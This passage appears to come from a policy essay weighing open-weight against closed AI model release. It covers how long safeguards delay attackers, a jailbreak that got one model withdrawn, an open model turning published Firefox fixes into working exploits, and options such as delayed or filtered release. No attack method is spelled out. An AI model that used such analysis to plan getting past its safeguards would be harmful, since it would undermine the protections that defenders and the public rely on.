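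On 1 December, Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which has a similar score to Fable 5 on Raschka's index of general ability. No closed model before Fable 5 had scored as high as Ergo. Less than six months earlier, Amazon's researchers had reported the jailbreak that led to Fable 5 being taken offline. Nobody can take Ergo offline, because its weights are public. The score doesn't show that Ergo is as good at hacking as Fable 5.

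### Safeguards as a way to gain time

An attacker who wants what a closed model can do has two options, to beat its safeguards or to wait for an open model that is equally good. If beating the safeguards takes *E* months and the open model is *L* months away, a patient attacker loses only

min(*E*, *L*)

months. With a lag of six months, safeguards that take two months to beat gain two months, and safeguards that take six months to beat gain six. Unbreakable safeguards would also gain six. So when open models follow closely, a developer doesn't need perfect safeguards to get the full benefit, and a jailbreak that appears after the open model costs little. The same limit applies to removing the ability from a closed model.

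A delay of a few months is valuable if defenders use it. Defenders against hacking can, because the same closed model finds flaws for them to repair. If they repaired half of the remaining serious flaws every two months, an eighth would be left after six months. The regulatory news service MLex reported that a growing number of financial firms were getting access to Mythos when Andrew Strait of the UK institute warned that he expected open models to match it within months.

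Fixes also have to reach users. In October 2026 a team at Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the updates reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A software publisher that takes weeks to distribute a fix could therefore lose much of the time that safeguards gained.

In biology the time is harder to use, because a vaccine or a new system for screening orders of genetic material can take years, and some of that time has already run out. Anthropic and OpenAI first put their strongest protections on models in mid-2025. About a year later, SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both biology and hacking. The abilities that worried the two companies in 2025 are therefore probably available now in models with hardly any safeguards. If so, the safeguards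 on today's closed models mainly protect against misuse of abilities that open models don't yet have.

The lag also depends on what the developers of open models choose to publish. If the strongest developers withheld models above some level of danger, *L* would grow, and good safeguards on closed models would provide more time.

### The case for publishing everything

Open-weight models have benefits, and AISI describes several despite its concern about misuse. People can run the models without sending data to anyone, adapt them to a particular task, and rely on them not to change. They are also cheap. A long simulated attack cost the institute about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and would cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at list prices, though attackers can benefit from the lower price as well as defenders.

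Researchers need weights for much of the safety work described above, such as Wolf and colleagues' tests on Llama models and some of AISI's own work. Supporters of release also argue that defence improves when more people can audit a system for weaknesses, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Hugging Face's use of an open model to investigate the attack on its platform is a small example.

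The other main reason is control. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants on a phone with no signal. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compares today's leading AI companies to the company that once tried to own access to the web. Mozilla has long campaigned for openness, but its concern is reasonable. When the US government acted against Fable 5, everyone who depended on the model lost it the same evening. Nobody can withdraw a model that users have already downloaded, even if it is dangerous.

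These reasons are convincing for most models. They are weaker for a model that could help a novice kill thousands of people, because one attacker could do more harm than many auditors could prevent, and the developer can't reverse the release.

### Release with conditions

Publishing only models below a danger threshold keeps most of the benefits of open release. OpenAI did this when it released gpt-oss openly but kept ChatGPT agent, a model it treated as "High" in biology, on its own servers. The approach requires a worst-case test like OpenAI's, and fewer new models will qualify over time if the threshold doesn't change. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach "High" if progress continues at a similar pace.

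A developer can also delay releasing a model's weights. It first offers the model on its own service, watches how people misuse it, and lets outsiders test it, then releases the weights once defenders have had time to prepare. Moonshot's gaps of 11 and 12 days were long enough for a quick government test of K3 but far too short for software companies to fix the flaws such a model might find. A delay of six months or a year would give them that time, and by then other open models may have caught up, so the release would make less difference. But a delay that long would hurt the developer commercially, because a year-old model attracts few users. A fixed delay also doesn't address dangers that defenders can't remedy in the time available.

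Filtered opening, as in *Deep Ignorance* or, more weakly, K3.1 Pro, is the only one of these options meant to protect a model after someone has downloaded it. The filtering experiments revealed some of its limits, and outsiders also have trouble checking it. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included a full account of the training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) is optimistic about technical protections in general but says that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop them for the most capable open models. A developer that pays for careful filtering gets a slightly less knowledgeable model, while most of the safety benefit goes to other people.

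### Closed models and concentrated control

For models with the most dangerous abilities, the strongest argument is for keeping the weights closed and giving vetted users access, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5. The developer keeps the safeguards that would stop working if people could download the model, and defenders get the tools early. This also leaves time to prepare, which publishing the weights would end.

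Its drawback is that a few companies, and the governments with power over them, decide who may use the strongest tools. A researcher whom Anthropic does not approve, or a country that the United States distrusts, cannot use them. Companies also have a commercial reason to call their models too dangerous to publish, which is one reason for outsiders to check the claim. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, look for other ways to pursue the aims of open release when release itself is risky. A company could, for instance, give independent researchers deep access on its own machines, or let people outside the company help decide who gets approved.

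Developers can also choose a middle option, such as sending the weights only to approved institutions. This would give a university far more freedom than an online service does, but any recipient could leak the weights, and a leak is as permanent as a public release.

Governments have so far left release decisions mostly to developers. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against one. A US ban would have had limited effect on the lag, since the leading open model on Raschka's index is Chinese and the best American one is about three months behind it.
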